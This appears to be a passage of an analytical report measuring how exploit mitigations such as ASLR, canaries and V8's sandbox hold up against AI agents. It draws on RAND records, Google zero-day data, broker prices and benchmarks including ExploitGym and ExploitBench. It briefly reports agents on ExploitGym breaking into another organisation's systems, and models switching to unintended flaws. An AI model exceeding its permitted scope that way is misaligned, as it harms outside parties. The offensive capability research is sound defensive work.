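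So mitigations closed off the group's favourite technique without any visible effect on its output. This is discouraging, but the records cover only exploits that BUSBY finished. If canaries had made half of all stack flaws useless, the developers would have dropped those early and spent the usual few weeks on the rest. We can therefore use the records to study the labour that goes into a successful exploit, but not π_e, the term in Pesoli and colleagues' cost formula for the share of flaws that anyone can exploit. The developers may also have become more skilled, which would hide any increase in the difficulty of their work.

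The exploit developers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed did think that mitigations made their work harder. To get past protections such as Control Flow Guard, Microsoft's version of control-flow integrity, they might need additional exploits, which lengthened the search. They thought mitigations removed the easier flaws but could still be overcome.

Ben Hawkes, who then led Google's zero-day research team, Project Zero, expressed a similar view after Miller's 2019 talk. He wrote that progress on browser mitigations had stalled and that exploit developers were ahead for the time being. He was struck by Microsoft's new acceptance that mitigations and sandboxes alone would not solve the problem. Among other changes, Miller had proposed moving developers to safer languages such as Rust.

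### Zero-days in attacks

Google counts the zero-days that attackers use across the industry. The table gives figures from its latest report, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), except for the enterprise share in 2023. That figure comes from ThaiCERT's summary of the previous report, *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
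| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All zero-days | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| In operating systems | 33 | 31 | 39 |
| In mobile operating systems | 17 | 9 | 15 |
| Share in enterprise products | 37% | 46% | 48% |

Google's yearly total has stayed between 60 and 100 for about five years, higher than before 2021. Google keeps revising the figures as older attacks are discovered, so the 2025 figure will probably rise a little too. ThaiCERT gives 98 for 2023 and 75 for 2024.

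Mitigations have clearly not made zero-day attacks rare, but the total number of exploited zero-days is a poor measure of their effect. It counts flaws rather than attacks, so an effective mitigation can raise it. Ten attacks that use one flaw each add ten to the total. If a new protection forces attackers to chain three flaws and half of them give up, the remaining five attacks add fifteen. Charrier and colleagues think something like this happened on phones, where several of the chains that researchers discovered in 2025 had three or more flaws. They also point out that researchers recovered more complete chains than in earlier years, which raises the total even if attackers' behaviour doesn't change.

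Browsers, which have some of the strongest protections of any software, accounted for less than 10% of zero-days in 2025, a historic low after heavy exploitation in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that browser hardening works, but add that attackers have become better at hiding. Every browser sandbox escape they analysed from 2025 exploited the underlying operating system or device-specific components rather than a general flaw in the browser's own sandbox.

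Attackers exploited more zero-days in enterprise products instead. About half of the 43 enterprise zero-days in 2025 were in security and networking equipment, which companies often expose to the internet and rarely monitor well. Many of the flaws were basic, such as failing to check input or a user's permissions. Attackers can often use these flaws to run code reliably without corrupting memory, so ASLR, canaries and memory tagging do not prevent these attacks. One exploit chain that Google collected, which targeted a SonicWall remote-access appliance, combined three flaws, none of them memory errors. Memory corruption made up only about 35% of all zero-days in 2025.

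Mitigations also protect only the components that use them. In one case, attackers sent malicious pictures to owners of Samsung phones. The image library that processed the pictures had no control-flow protection and ran outside a sandbox, so a single memory error gave the attackers access to all the photos and videos on the phone. Google has not confirmed that this flaw was a zero-day, but attackers exploited two other flaws as zero-days in 2025 under the same conditions.

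These data don't clearly show who can still afford zero-days. In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more of them to commercial spyware makers than to traditional government espionage groups, but according to SecurityWeek's *Google*, the company could attribute fewer than half of the total. It linked nine to financially motivated criminals, compared with five in 2024 and ten in 2023. If mitigations had made zero-days too expensive for everyone but governments and their suppliers, that number should be close to zero. Criminals seem to have kept using zero-days largely by attacking enterprise products.

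This may also explain an apparent contradiction between Microsoft's evidence and Google's. Miller reported in his slides that many attackers had turned from exploits to tricking people, for example by phishing for passwords. But exploitation is now the most common way in among the break-ins that Google's Mandiant division investigates, ahead of phishing and stolen passwords. Mandiant's clients are not a random sample of victims, but the switch to phishing no longer looks permanent. SecurityWeek counts 25 zero-days in Microsoft's products in 2025, more than the 18 exploited flaws that Weston counted for 2015. The counts follow different rules, so they don't establish an increase, but they give no sign that the number kept falling.

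### The cost of developing an exploit

The three-week development time and the 5.7% yearly rediscovery rate in the cost models come from RAND's records. The three-week figure is a median of 22 days. BUSBY finished almost a third of its exploits within a week, but 10% took more than 90 days and the slowest took 955. Two exploits took more than two years because of reliability problems, and at least one of them worked in the laboratory but not on real targets.

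Ablon and Bogart also estimate a minimum labour cost. They assume a salary of $150,000 plus 40% in overheads, which comes to about $805 per working day. Finding a usable flaw takes about 21 working days on average, according to exploit developers they interviewed, and writing the exploit takes about 16.

(21.45 + 15.73) × $804.60 ≈ $29,915

About $17,000 of this pays for finding the flaw and $13,000 for writing the exploit. The estimate leaves out failed searches, equipment and the upkeep of the finished exploit. Still, it suggests that the search already cost more than the exploit, so AI that only wrote exploits would have saved less than half of the labour.

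Very few people could do this work. The three most productive of the 21 BUSBY researchers listed by Ablon and Bogart wrote about 45% of the group's exploits. One of the three worked only on Linux and wrote 41. Books, courses and published examples became much easier to get from about 2007, but people in the field still thought that writing an exploit for a new flaw took real skill. An expert who already had the building blocks for a platform could reuse them whenever a new flaw turned up, while a newcomer had to deal with every mitigation for the first time.

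The flaws behind exploits stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years. A quarter became public in less than 18 months, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. Exploits may not last as long as these figures suggest, because a new mitigation or an ordinary rewrite of the surrounding code can break an exploit while its flaw is still secret. Buyers did not seem to expect seven years of use. One development team said that its customers were content with 12 months, and that it liked its exploits to expire after 18 months so that it could sell new ones.

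Ablon and Bogart's data came from only one group, which had removed some exploits because they were too sensitive. Better data has been hard to find. When RAND later modelled the costs and lifespans of cyber weapons for the US Marine Corps, it again had trouble with the number and quality of its sources.

### Prices and bounties

If mitigations make exploits harder to produce, exploit prices should rise. Ablon and Bogart report prices from around 2016 that people in the trade told them. Two later sets of prices are offers from Crowdfense, a company based in the United Arab Emirates that buys exploits. Apple World Today's *Crowddfense offering up to $3 million for a zero-day exploit* covers an offer the company made as a startup, and SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program* covers its 2024 price list.

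| Source | Exploit | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ablon and Bogart, about 2016 | Most exploits sold to governments | $50,000–100,000 |
| Ablon and Bogart, about 2016 | Full iPhone chain | Rarely $1 million |
| Crowdfense, early offer | iPhone, Android, Mac or Windows | Up to $3 million |
| Crowdfense, 2024 | iPhone | $5–7 million |
| Crowdfense, 2024 | Android | Up to $5 million |
| Crowdfense, 2024 | Safari browser | Up to $3.5 million |
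| Crowdfense, 2024 | Chrome browser | Up to $3 million |

At face value, these figures show the top price for an iPhone exploit rising at least five- to sevenfold in about eight years, but the comparison is fairly weak because the first figure describes sales and the last is an advertisement. A broker may advertise a high price to attract sellers and then pay less, or buy nothing. Ablon and Bogart heard that exploit sellers routinely exaggerate their prices to anyone who might publish them, in order to influence the market. But they also spoke to a firm that claimed to charge three to five times the prices on the public list of Zerodium, another broker, so published prices could be too high or too low. Crowdfense's own offer rose less, to roughly twice its early level.

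Prices also rise when more buyers want the product. Phones hold far more personal information than they did in 2016, and spyware makers have sold access to more governments. Ablon and Bogart thought that most of the price of a zero-day came from its usefulness and scarcity, with labour a smaller part. Their figures don't fully support this for ordinary exploits, since $30,000 of labour is 30–60% of a price between $50,000 and $100,000. The claim fits the best chains much better, since even if an iPhone chain needed five exploits at $30,000 of labour each, labour would explain only 15% of a $1 million price.

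Comparing prices within one list avoids some of these problems, because the same buyer set them at the same time. In 2024, Crowdfense offered up to $3.5 million for an exploit of Safari, the iPhone's browser, and $5–7 million for an exploit of the iPhone itself. Some of that gap may reflect the further protections between the browser and the rest of the phone, but some of it exists because access to the whole phone is worth more to a spy.

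Software makers offer bounties, which are rewards for reporting security problems, including ways to bypass mitigations. Ablon and Bogart mention a top reward of $100,000 from Microsoft for techniques that defeat its mitigations. The average payment for an ordinary flaw on two large bounty platforms was between about $300 and $650, so Microsoft's top reward was more than 150 times as large. A bypass is worth more because it can work with many different flaws. But a bounty only shows what the maker will pay to learn about a problem, and an attacker may be willing to pay far more to keep it secret. Ablon and Bogart cite estimates that governments and criminals pay about ten times as much as makers do, though usually for a finished exploit.

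Changes in what a bounty covers may be more revealing than its size. In June 2018, Microsoft announced in *Security Research & Defense* that it was removing Control Flow Guard, which had been in use since about 2015, from its bounty for mitigation bypasses. A company might drop a protection from a bounty because researchers have found too many bypasses, because it already knows which weaknesses it has to fix, or because it plans to replace the protection. In each case, it no longer thinks the next bypass is worth a large reward.

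All of these prices predate the April 2026 jump in AI exploit writing, so they are a baseline for testing the rival price predictions of Payer and of Pesoli and colleagues.

### Measuring a single mitigation

Even with complete records of attacks and accurate prices, it would be hard to tell how much any one mitigation contributed. Mathias Payer's blog, Nebelwelt, describes a 2017 panel of three specialists in attacks and defences. They agreed that control-flow integrity makes exploitation harder, but said that how much harder was difficult to measure and depended on the program. Control-flow integrity helps less in browsers, where an attacker can make the browser generate new code, and in kernels, where data-only attacks are especially direct.

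The value of a mitigation also depends on what else is already in place. ASLR and non-executable memory are much stronger together, because ASLR hinders the code reuse that non-executable memory leaves open. Other combinations can make some attacks easier. For instance, shuffling the heap layout makes it harder to overflow from one object into another of the same kind, but may put objects of other kinds within reach. Adding up the separate effects of several mitigations could therefore greatly overstate or understate their combined effect.

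Researchers had no standard way to test security either. The panel complained that people who proposed defences measured how much the defences slowed programs down, often on a favourable selection of tests, and said the field needed similar benchmarks for how much harder an attack becomes. An attacker can prove that a defence has failed by breaking it. As Payer put it, "you cannot argue against a root shell", meaning a command line with full control of the machine. The defence's designers have no equally convincing way to show that it works.

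Such benchmarks were impractical when they relied on human experts. A fair test would need many attempts by equally skilled people to exploit the same flaw, with and without the mitigation, and each attempt would take about three weeks. At RAND's labour costs, a hundred attempts would cost over a million dollars, and anyone who tried the same flaw twice would remember the first attempt. AI agents remove both the labour cost and the memory of earlier attempts.

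### How much cost, for whom and for how long

The cost of attacking up-to-date phones and browsers probably rose the most. Attackers used to need only one flaw, but now they often need three or more. At RAND's minimum of $30,000 per flaw, the cost of labour rises from $30,000 to at least $90,000. The rise in top prices suggests a five- to sevenfold increase, but part of that rise reflects growing demand, and the figures may compare real sale prices with optimistic advertised ones. An increase of about three- to sevenfold therefore seems plausible, with the upper end less likely. In the worked example, defenders needed a sixfold increase to offset AI that made everything ten times cheaper. Earlier mitigations may have come close to a sixfold increase on the best-protected products, but they took a decade or more.

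For attackers who choose enterprise appliances, the increase seems to have been small, since many of the flaws they use don't involve memory. The companies that own these appliances are also often slow to fix them. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. These companies would benefit most from mitigations because they leave known flaws open longest, but mitigations often help least in the products attackers favour.

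BUSBY's specialists kept writing exploits at the same speed, while mass exploitation of Windows largely died out. One explanation is that mitigations raised the skill an attacker needed much more than the time an expert had to spend. A few dozen specialists could keep up with each new protection, but most criminals couldn't and moved to phishing and easier targets. If this is right, much of the protection came from a shortage of experts, and an AI system that can do an expert's work removes that shortage for everyone who can use it.

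Individual mitigations seem to have kept their full value for only a few years. BUSBY had moved from the stack to the heap by about 2010, roughly three years after the stack stopped being the easier target. About three years after introducing Control Flow Guard, Microsoft stopped paying for bypasses of it. The combined effect of mitigations lasted longer because Microsoft kept adding protections while attackers worked around the old ones. Exploitation of Windows was still declining when Miller spoke in 2019, nine years after its peak. Human specialists needed roughly three years to adapt, which gave Microsoft enough time to prepare the next mitigation.

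## Controlled experiments with mitigations switched on and off

AI agents can run the kind of test that Payer's 2017 panel wanted, often for a few dozen dollars an attempt, and three studies from 2026 used them this way. The largest tested agents on the same flaws with standard protections off and then on. Another measured how far agents get against a browser component with all its usual protections on, and the earliest added several protections to one small program. All three measure only the work of developing an exploit on a test machine.

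### The same flaws with and without protections

ExploitGym, a test that Wang and colleagues published in May, contains 898 flaws that the software's makers have already fixed. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects, 185 are in V8 and 193 are in the Linux kernel. For each one, an AI agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent has two hours to write an exploit that runs unauthorized code. To prove success, it must retrieve a secret it can't reach any other way. A second AI agent checks that the exploit used the intended flaw.

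Wang and colleagues first ran every model with the protections off, then re-ran the tasks each model had solved with the protections on. For ordinary programs, the protections were stack canaries and ASLR. For V8, they were ASLR and the engine's inner sandbox. For the kernel, they were KASLR and a setting that blocks ordinary users from some kernel features. The table shows how many flaws each model exploited with the protections off and then on.

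| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total | Share surviving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 | 6% |
| Four weaker models combined | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 | 0% |

The protections stopped most of every model's exploits. In one case Wang and colleagues describe in detail, GPT-5.4 started from an input that crashed only a debugging version of V8 and managed to run its own code with the protections off, but failed with them on.

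These results give a rough value for π_e, the share of flaws that an attacker can exploit, in the cost formula of Pesoli and colleagues. With the protections on, an attacker using Mythos Preview needs about 3.5 times as many flaws to get the same number of working exploits. The factor is 5.7 with GPT-5.5 and 18 with GPT-5.4. The worked example required a factor of six, but the protections in ExploitGym have been standard for years, so attackers already faced them before AI. To offset the advantage AI gives attackers, defenders would need new protections of similar strength.

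The protections matter less when measured in dollars. With them off, GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per attempt on average, or about $260 for each flaw it exploited. If attempts cost the same with the protections on, each exploited flaw would cost about $1,500. RAND estimated that the human labour to write one exploit cost about $13,000. This comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because RAND's exploits had to be good enough for a professional group to use, while many of ExploitGym's would be only one part of a chain of exploits. Even so, the saving from AI looks larger than the cost these protections add.

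### Do protections lose value as models improve?

The share of exploits that survived rises steadily with model ability, which suggests that protections stop a smaller share of exploits from better attackers. The differences are probably too large to be chance. If Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had the same true survival rate, a gap this wide would appear only about 3% of the time. The weaker models' survival rate of zero is less conclusive, because even if 6% of their exploits could survive, as for GPT-5.4, there would be about an 11% chance of losing all 38.

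The trend holds for ordinary programs, where the survival rates of the top three models were 5%, 14% and 23%, and for V8, where they were 0%, 11% and 45%. It doesn't hold for the kernel, where GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview both with and without protections, and GPT-5.4's only exploit still worked with them on. The kernel numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, since two more surviving exploits would have given Mythos Preview a higher survival rate than GPT-5.5.

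One bias in the experiment works against the trend. A stronger model exploits harder flaws as well as easy ones, and exploits for harder flaws are presumably more likely to fail against added protections. If the protections were equally effective against every model, the strongest model's exploits should have had the lowest survival rate.

Another bias could produce the trend artificially. Wang and colleagues re-ran only the tasks that a model had already solved, and gave it a single attempt at each. A model that solved a task partly by luck may fail the second time even if nothing has changed, and they don't report a second run with the protections off to show how often this happens. In the ExploitBench study, described below, when Mythos Preview managed to exploit a flaw at all, it typically did so in two runs out of three. If it were equally consistent on ExploitGym, only about 105 of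 its 157 exploits would have worked again with the protections off, and the protections would have let through 43% of those, rather than 29% of all 157.

A less consistent model would lose more exploits to bad luck. That could explain the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because the protections would be equally effective against both if GPT-5.5 repeated its successes about 40% of the time. For the same explanation to work for GPT-5.4, it would have to repeat its successes only 13% of the time, which seems too low. So the protections probably stop a smaller share of exploits as models improve, but these figures may exaggerate how quickly that share falls.

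In absolute terms, the protections stopped more exploits from the stronger models: 112 from Mythos Preview, 99 from GPT-5.5 and 51 from GPT-5.4. Defenders should also care about how many exploits get through, since those are the ones that do harm, but turning the protections off would be a bigger mistake now than a year ago.

The same table allows a rough estimate of how long the protections delay attackers. With them on, Mythos Preview exploited 45 flaws, slightly fewer than the 54 that GPT-5.4 exploited with them off. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026 and Mythos Preview from April, so by this measure the protections set attackers back by about a month. Comparing only OpenAI's models suggests a longer delay. GPT-5.5 came out seven weeks after GPT-5.4, but with the protections on it exploited far fewer flaws than GPT-5.4 did with them off. Either way, the delay seems to be a matter of months,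 whereas human specialists took roughly three years to adapt to earlier mitigations.

### What the two-hour limit hides

Mythos Preview ran out of time on 24% of tasks and GPT-5.5 on 36%. Wang and colleagues also gave two models six hours per task with the protections off. Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks at the end. Across all models and runs, including the six-hour ones, agents exploited 239 of the 898 flaws.

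The time limit probably matters even more with the protections on, but the longer runs did not cover that case. In the ExploitBench runs where Mythos Preview escaped V8's inner sandbox, it took an average of two hours and five minutes to do so, which is longer than ExploitGym allowed for the whole exploit. A short time limit can therefore make a protection that only slows an attacker look like one that stops it.

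We also don't know how many of the flaws are exploitable. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that they think 60–70% of the flaws, or about 580, allow an attacker to run code with the protections off. Mythos Preview exploited just over a quarter of those. Without a similar estimate for the protected versions, we can't tell how many of the 112 exploits it lost had become impossible and how many had only become harder. More computing power would recover only the ones that had become harder.

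Other features of the design make the protections look weaker than they would be in a real attack. The agents could reset the target after a failed attempt and try again, so crashing a program carried no risk of alerting a defender. They also started with a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it, which an attacker with a new flaw would have to work out.

The scoring also omits some successes. Mythos Preview captured the secret in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it used a different flaw from the intended one. GPT-5.5 did the same in 90 of its 210 captures. Wang and colleagues exclude these captures because they are measuring how exploitable each particular flaw is, but an attacker wouldn't mind which flaw worked. Sometimes the agent noticed a more useful flaw next to the intended one, and occasionally it gave up on the intended flaw and searched for another. This suggests that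 AI agents can often find the second flaw they need to get past a barrier such as KASLR. However, the benchmark uses old versions of software, which contain other flaws that the models may have learned about in training, so second flaws should be harder to find in an up-to-date system.

Comparisons between companies' models need some care. Wang and colleagues say Mythos Preview had an extra instruction file that the other models lacked, but Cheng and colleagues, whose company ran those trials, say all models had identical prompts. Claude was also the only judge of the Anthropic runs. In a check against human experts, it was right in 56 of 58 cases, and both mistakes favoured the agent. Some of the weaker models scored low partly because they gave up early after judging a flaw impossible to exploit, and GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. These problems should have little effect on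 comparisons of the same model with mitigations on and off, as long as it had the same instructions and judge both times.

The published results compare all the tested protections on with all of them off, so the experiment can't show which protection caused the difference. It also did not vary control-flow integrity, shadow stacks or memory tagging, and it left out Windows and phones.

### Where agents stop against a fully protected engine

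An overall success rate doesn't show which obstacle stopped an agent. In *ExploitBench*, published the same month, Lee and Brumley (2026) tried to measure this on 41 flaws in V8, with the engine's normal protections on throughout. They chose V8 partly because it is a notoriously hard target. Each agent got the source code, a short description and the fix for the flaw, but no input that triggered it. It had 300 turns, each a round of reasoning followed by one action, and three separate runs at each flaw.

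Lee and Brumley group the test's 16 steps into five stages. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model took to each stage in the best of its three runs. The last column gives the highest count among the other seven models.

| Stage | Steps | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Best of the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach the flawed code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger the flaw | 3 | 37 | 27 | 24 |
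| Gain some control of memory inside V8's sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 16 |
| Learn addresses or access memory outside it | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Redirect the program, then run chosen code | 2 | 18 | 1 | 0 |

The automatic check runs each exploit three times, each with a different memory layout, and gives credit only if the step succeeds every time. This matters because an exploit that works by luck, or relies on an address the agent saw earlier, would be of little use on someone else's machine. A later audit found 429 submissions that contained fixed addresses, and none earned credit.

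The inner sandbox was the biggest obstacle. The eight publicly available models gained some control inside it a total of 54 times but got out only twice. Mythos Preview got out in 21 of 35 cases. The sandbox stopped it on 14 of the 23 flaws it failed to exploit fully. Once outside, it nearly always managed to run its own code.

More time might not have helped the weaker models. They stopped with widely varying numbers of turns left, so Lee and Brumley think they lacked the ability to continue, not the budget. The sandbox worked much like a hard barrier for those models, but Mythos Preview could get past it more often than not. Whether a mitigation counts as friction or as a barrier therefore depends partly on the attacker, so it is risky to label it permanently as either.

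Additional attempts did help Mythos Preview. In a second set of runs, the software sent the models reminders, for instance to carry on when they stopped early. Mythos Preview reached code execution on 16 flaws, slightly fewer than the 18 in the first set, but some were new. Cheng and colleagues count 21 flaws across both sets, which is why both figures appear in accounts of the study.

Accounts of GPT-5.5 differ as well. In Lee and Brumley's main test, it never ran code of its own choosing. It did so on one flaw when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, at a cost of $17.80. A blog post, *ExploitBench* (2026), records that by 18 May, three days after the date on the paper, the public leaderboard showed GPT-5.5 succeeding on two flaws. Cheng and colleagues give the same number and say that it depended on a proprietary tool, so the leaderboard most likely included a further success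 with Codex. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley also works, writes that GPT-5.5 bypassed the sandbox for around half of the flaws. That doesn't match the paper, in which GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on about half of the flaws when it had reminders or used Codex, but hardly ever got out.

Mythos Preview's runs cost about $204 each, so three runs at each of 41 flaws cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each flaw it exploited. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of a flaw like these, even if it has already fixed the flaw. Producing an exploit for this kind of N-day therefore already cost much less than Google was willing to pay for one.

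But an attacker couldn't do much with such an exploit alone. Lee and Brumley tested V8 separately from the rest of the browser, so the exploit didn't have to get past Chrome's outer sandbox. Cheng and colleagues compare the result to taking control of a single browser tab. Lee and Brumley also didn't test whether an exploit works when the attacker is unsure of the target's exact version, or whether security software would detect it.

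Some of the exploits were surprisingly good, though. For one flaw, published exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview wrote one that almost always worked. Lee and the writer of an earlier exploit had discussed the same plan and dismissed it as too complex. Making exploits easier to write doesn't reduce what attackers lose through failed live attempts, but making them more reliable does, at least where success doesn't depend on guessing a secret.

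Mythos Preview did much better on ExploitBench than on ExploitGym, where it exploited 17 of 185 V8 flaws (9%) with the protections on. One reason is that, according to Epoch AI, experts knew or strongly suspected that ExploitBench's flaws would allow an attacker to run code, while ExploitGym includes many that may not. ExploitBench also gave agents the fix for each flaw and three attempts. How well the protections work depends a great deal on which flaws the attacker has.

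### Many protections on one small program

Sean Heelan's January experiment shows what AI agents can do with a flaw that is well suited to exploitation. Heelan used an agent to find a zero-day in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter, and then had agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 write exploits for it in six scenarios. The scenarios combined different protections, goals and restrictions such as a ban on fixed addresses. The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four.

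Most scenarios took less than an hour. A full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30, and Heelan gave each agent ten runs. In the hardest scenario, the agent had to write a file to disk despite ASLR, non-executable memory, strict control-flow integrity, a hardware shadow stack and a sandbox, among other protections. Heelan had also removed the interpreter's own file-handling functions. Solving it took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and $50, or about $150 counting the other agents working on the problem at the same time.

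At most, the full set of protections raised the cost about fivefold, from $30 to $150. This is a loose comparison because the two figures come from different models and the goal changed along with the protections. If it is about right, the increase is close to the one GPT-5.5 faced on ExploitGym. The extra $120 is small compared with the months of additional work that a fivefold increase could mean for a human expert.

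This result differs from ExploitGym's, where GPT-5.4, a newer model than GPT-5.2, lost nearly all its exploits once the protections were on. The main reason is probably the flaw. Both agents turned the QuickJS flaw into the ability to read and change the program's memory at will, while many of ExploitGym's flaws allow far less. The agents also had ten runs at one flaw instead of a single run at each of several hundred. The two results are consistent if standard protections prevent the exploitation of most weak flaws but do little against a strong one.

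Heelan also cautions that QuickJS has at least ten times less code than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox and is at least ten times less complex, so the models' success against it doesn't prove that they could have exploited those engines. ExploitBench has since provided some evidence on this point. Opus 4.7, a later model than Opus 4.5, didn't fully exploit any of the flaws it was tested on in V8, Chrome's engine.

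The other caveat is that the agents did not discover any general way to defeat a protection. They used known weaknesses and gaps in how people deploy these protections, as human exploit developers usually do. Closing known gaps could therefore still make a difference, which is mildly good news for defenders, but an agent that has read everything public about those gaps can try them all in an afternoon. A protection's design is also a poor guide to its value if the version on people's computers is incomplete.

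### Later models

Scores have risen quickly since May. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it released in September, compares that model with several others. All of these tests ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products. The ExploitBench score is the share of the ladder that a model climbs, with full marks for running its own code. The last column covers a newer set of V8 flaws that OpenAI put together itself.

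| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | V8 flaws from June to August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 30.4% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 28.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% | – |

OpenAI took the scores for Anthropic's Fable models from Mythos, which is the same model with fewer safeguards.

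GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which means it ran its own code in all 41 tasks with V8's protections on. Four months earlier, the best model had done so in 21. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may overstate the model's ability, because the flaws are public and its training data may have included them. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different known flaw that it recalled. It also had five attempts at each flaw, compared with three in the original study.

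Because of this concern, OpenAI built the newer set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0%, far below its perfect score on the older flaws. Memorization probably explains some of the drop, but the new test was also harder. It included official releases of Chrome as well as V8 alone, and OpenAI thinks some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, partly because of the 300-turn limit, and reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. So Lee and Brumley's finding that weaker models didn't need more turns no longer applies to all models.

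During this test, GPT-6 Astra also found two zero-days in the software and used them in its exploits to get past the protections.

The newer scores support the idea that protections block a smaller share of exploits as models improve. On ExploitGym, which has its protections off by default, GPT-6 Astra scored 1.4 times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol. On the new V8 flaws, with protections on, it scored 3.4 times as high, even when compared with Sol's better result. The same pattern appeared in May, when GPT-5.5 exploited 2.2 times as many flaws as GPT-5.4 with protections off and seven times as many with them on. The September comparison of Astra and Sol is weaker evidence because its two tests use different flaws.

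GPT-6 Astra's 42.4% on ExploitGym isn't directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 17% in May, because OpenAI used a revised version with 869 tasks and set no time limit. The revised version also keeps agents offline throughout. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that agents running ExploitGym had previously broken into another organisation's systems. If 60–70% of the flaws in the revised version are exploitable, GPT-6 Astra exploited roughly two-thirds of those it could have.

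OpenAI gives only one ExploitGym score per model, so its scores don't show the effect of turning protections on, but it made a similar comparison by accident. Its staff asked GPT-6 Astra to find and exploit new flaws in a widely used browser, with up to 64 agents working together. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the staff then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release. Adapting the exploit to the official release took another 12 hours. The extra protections therefore added about 40% to the time, much less than the factor of 3.5 for Mythos Preview on ExploitGym. However, this is a single case, and the model could reuse what it had already learned about the browser.

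An outside test, described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found clearer limits. It used challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges. According to OpenAI's system card, Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's staff did see such attacks, so the result may depend on how much computing power the testers provide and which targets they choose.

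### Open-weight models

Most attackers can't use these models as freely as the researchers did. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's normal safety filters back on, the filters blocked GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88% of tasks, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. Developers can't enforce filters on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, so those models may be a better guide to what ordinary criminals can do.

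In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3. The model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was soon to be released for download. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model in June. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from trying to write exploits.

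Kimi K3 did not run its own code in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. Its overall score was close to GPT-5.5's, which was equivalent to about 34% on the leaderboard in May, although the scoring may have differed. That would put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best public model on this test. Like the public models in Lee and Brumley's study, Kimi K3 could make some progress against V8 but couldn't complete an exploit, so V8's standard protections were still enough to stop an open-weight model as of July.

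The protections don't help where attackers can avoid them. UK AISI and CAISI also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, which they think would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts and got through 17 of the 32 steps on average. The network had no active defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a route through it. An attacker with Kimi K3 would do better to look for a weakly defended company than to try to break into an up-to-date browser.

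How long this lasts depends mostly on how quickly open-weight models improve. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months, or between November 2026 and May 2027. Against a model at that level, the standard protections in ExploitGym stopped about 70% of exploits within two hours, and V8's protections stopped a little over half of the exploits in ExploitBench.

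## Demonstrations by a frontier model against fully protected systems

The benchmarks gave AI agents known flaws in old versions of software. For their April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues mostly had the model look for flaws in current software and exploit the ones it found. They put a program and its source code on a machine with no internet access and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked in parallel, each starting from a different file, and a final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and serious.

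The details Carlini and colleagues give only partly support their statement that every exploit they discuss worked "on the fully hardened system, with all defenses enabled". One target lacked the relevant defences to begin with, and the best-known test left out the browser's sandbox. They couldn't fully describe most of the cases that fit the statement best, because the flaws were still unfixed.

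### A FreeBSD server without the usual protections

FreeBSD is a free operating system that runs mainly on servers. Without human help after the initial request, Mythos Preview scanned hundreds of files in the FreeBSD kernel over several hours, found a 17-year-old buffer overflow in the kernel's network file server, and wrote an exploit that gives anyone on the internet full control of a machine running that server.

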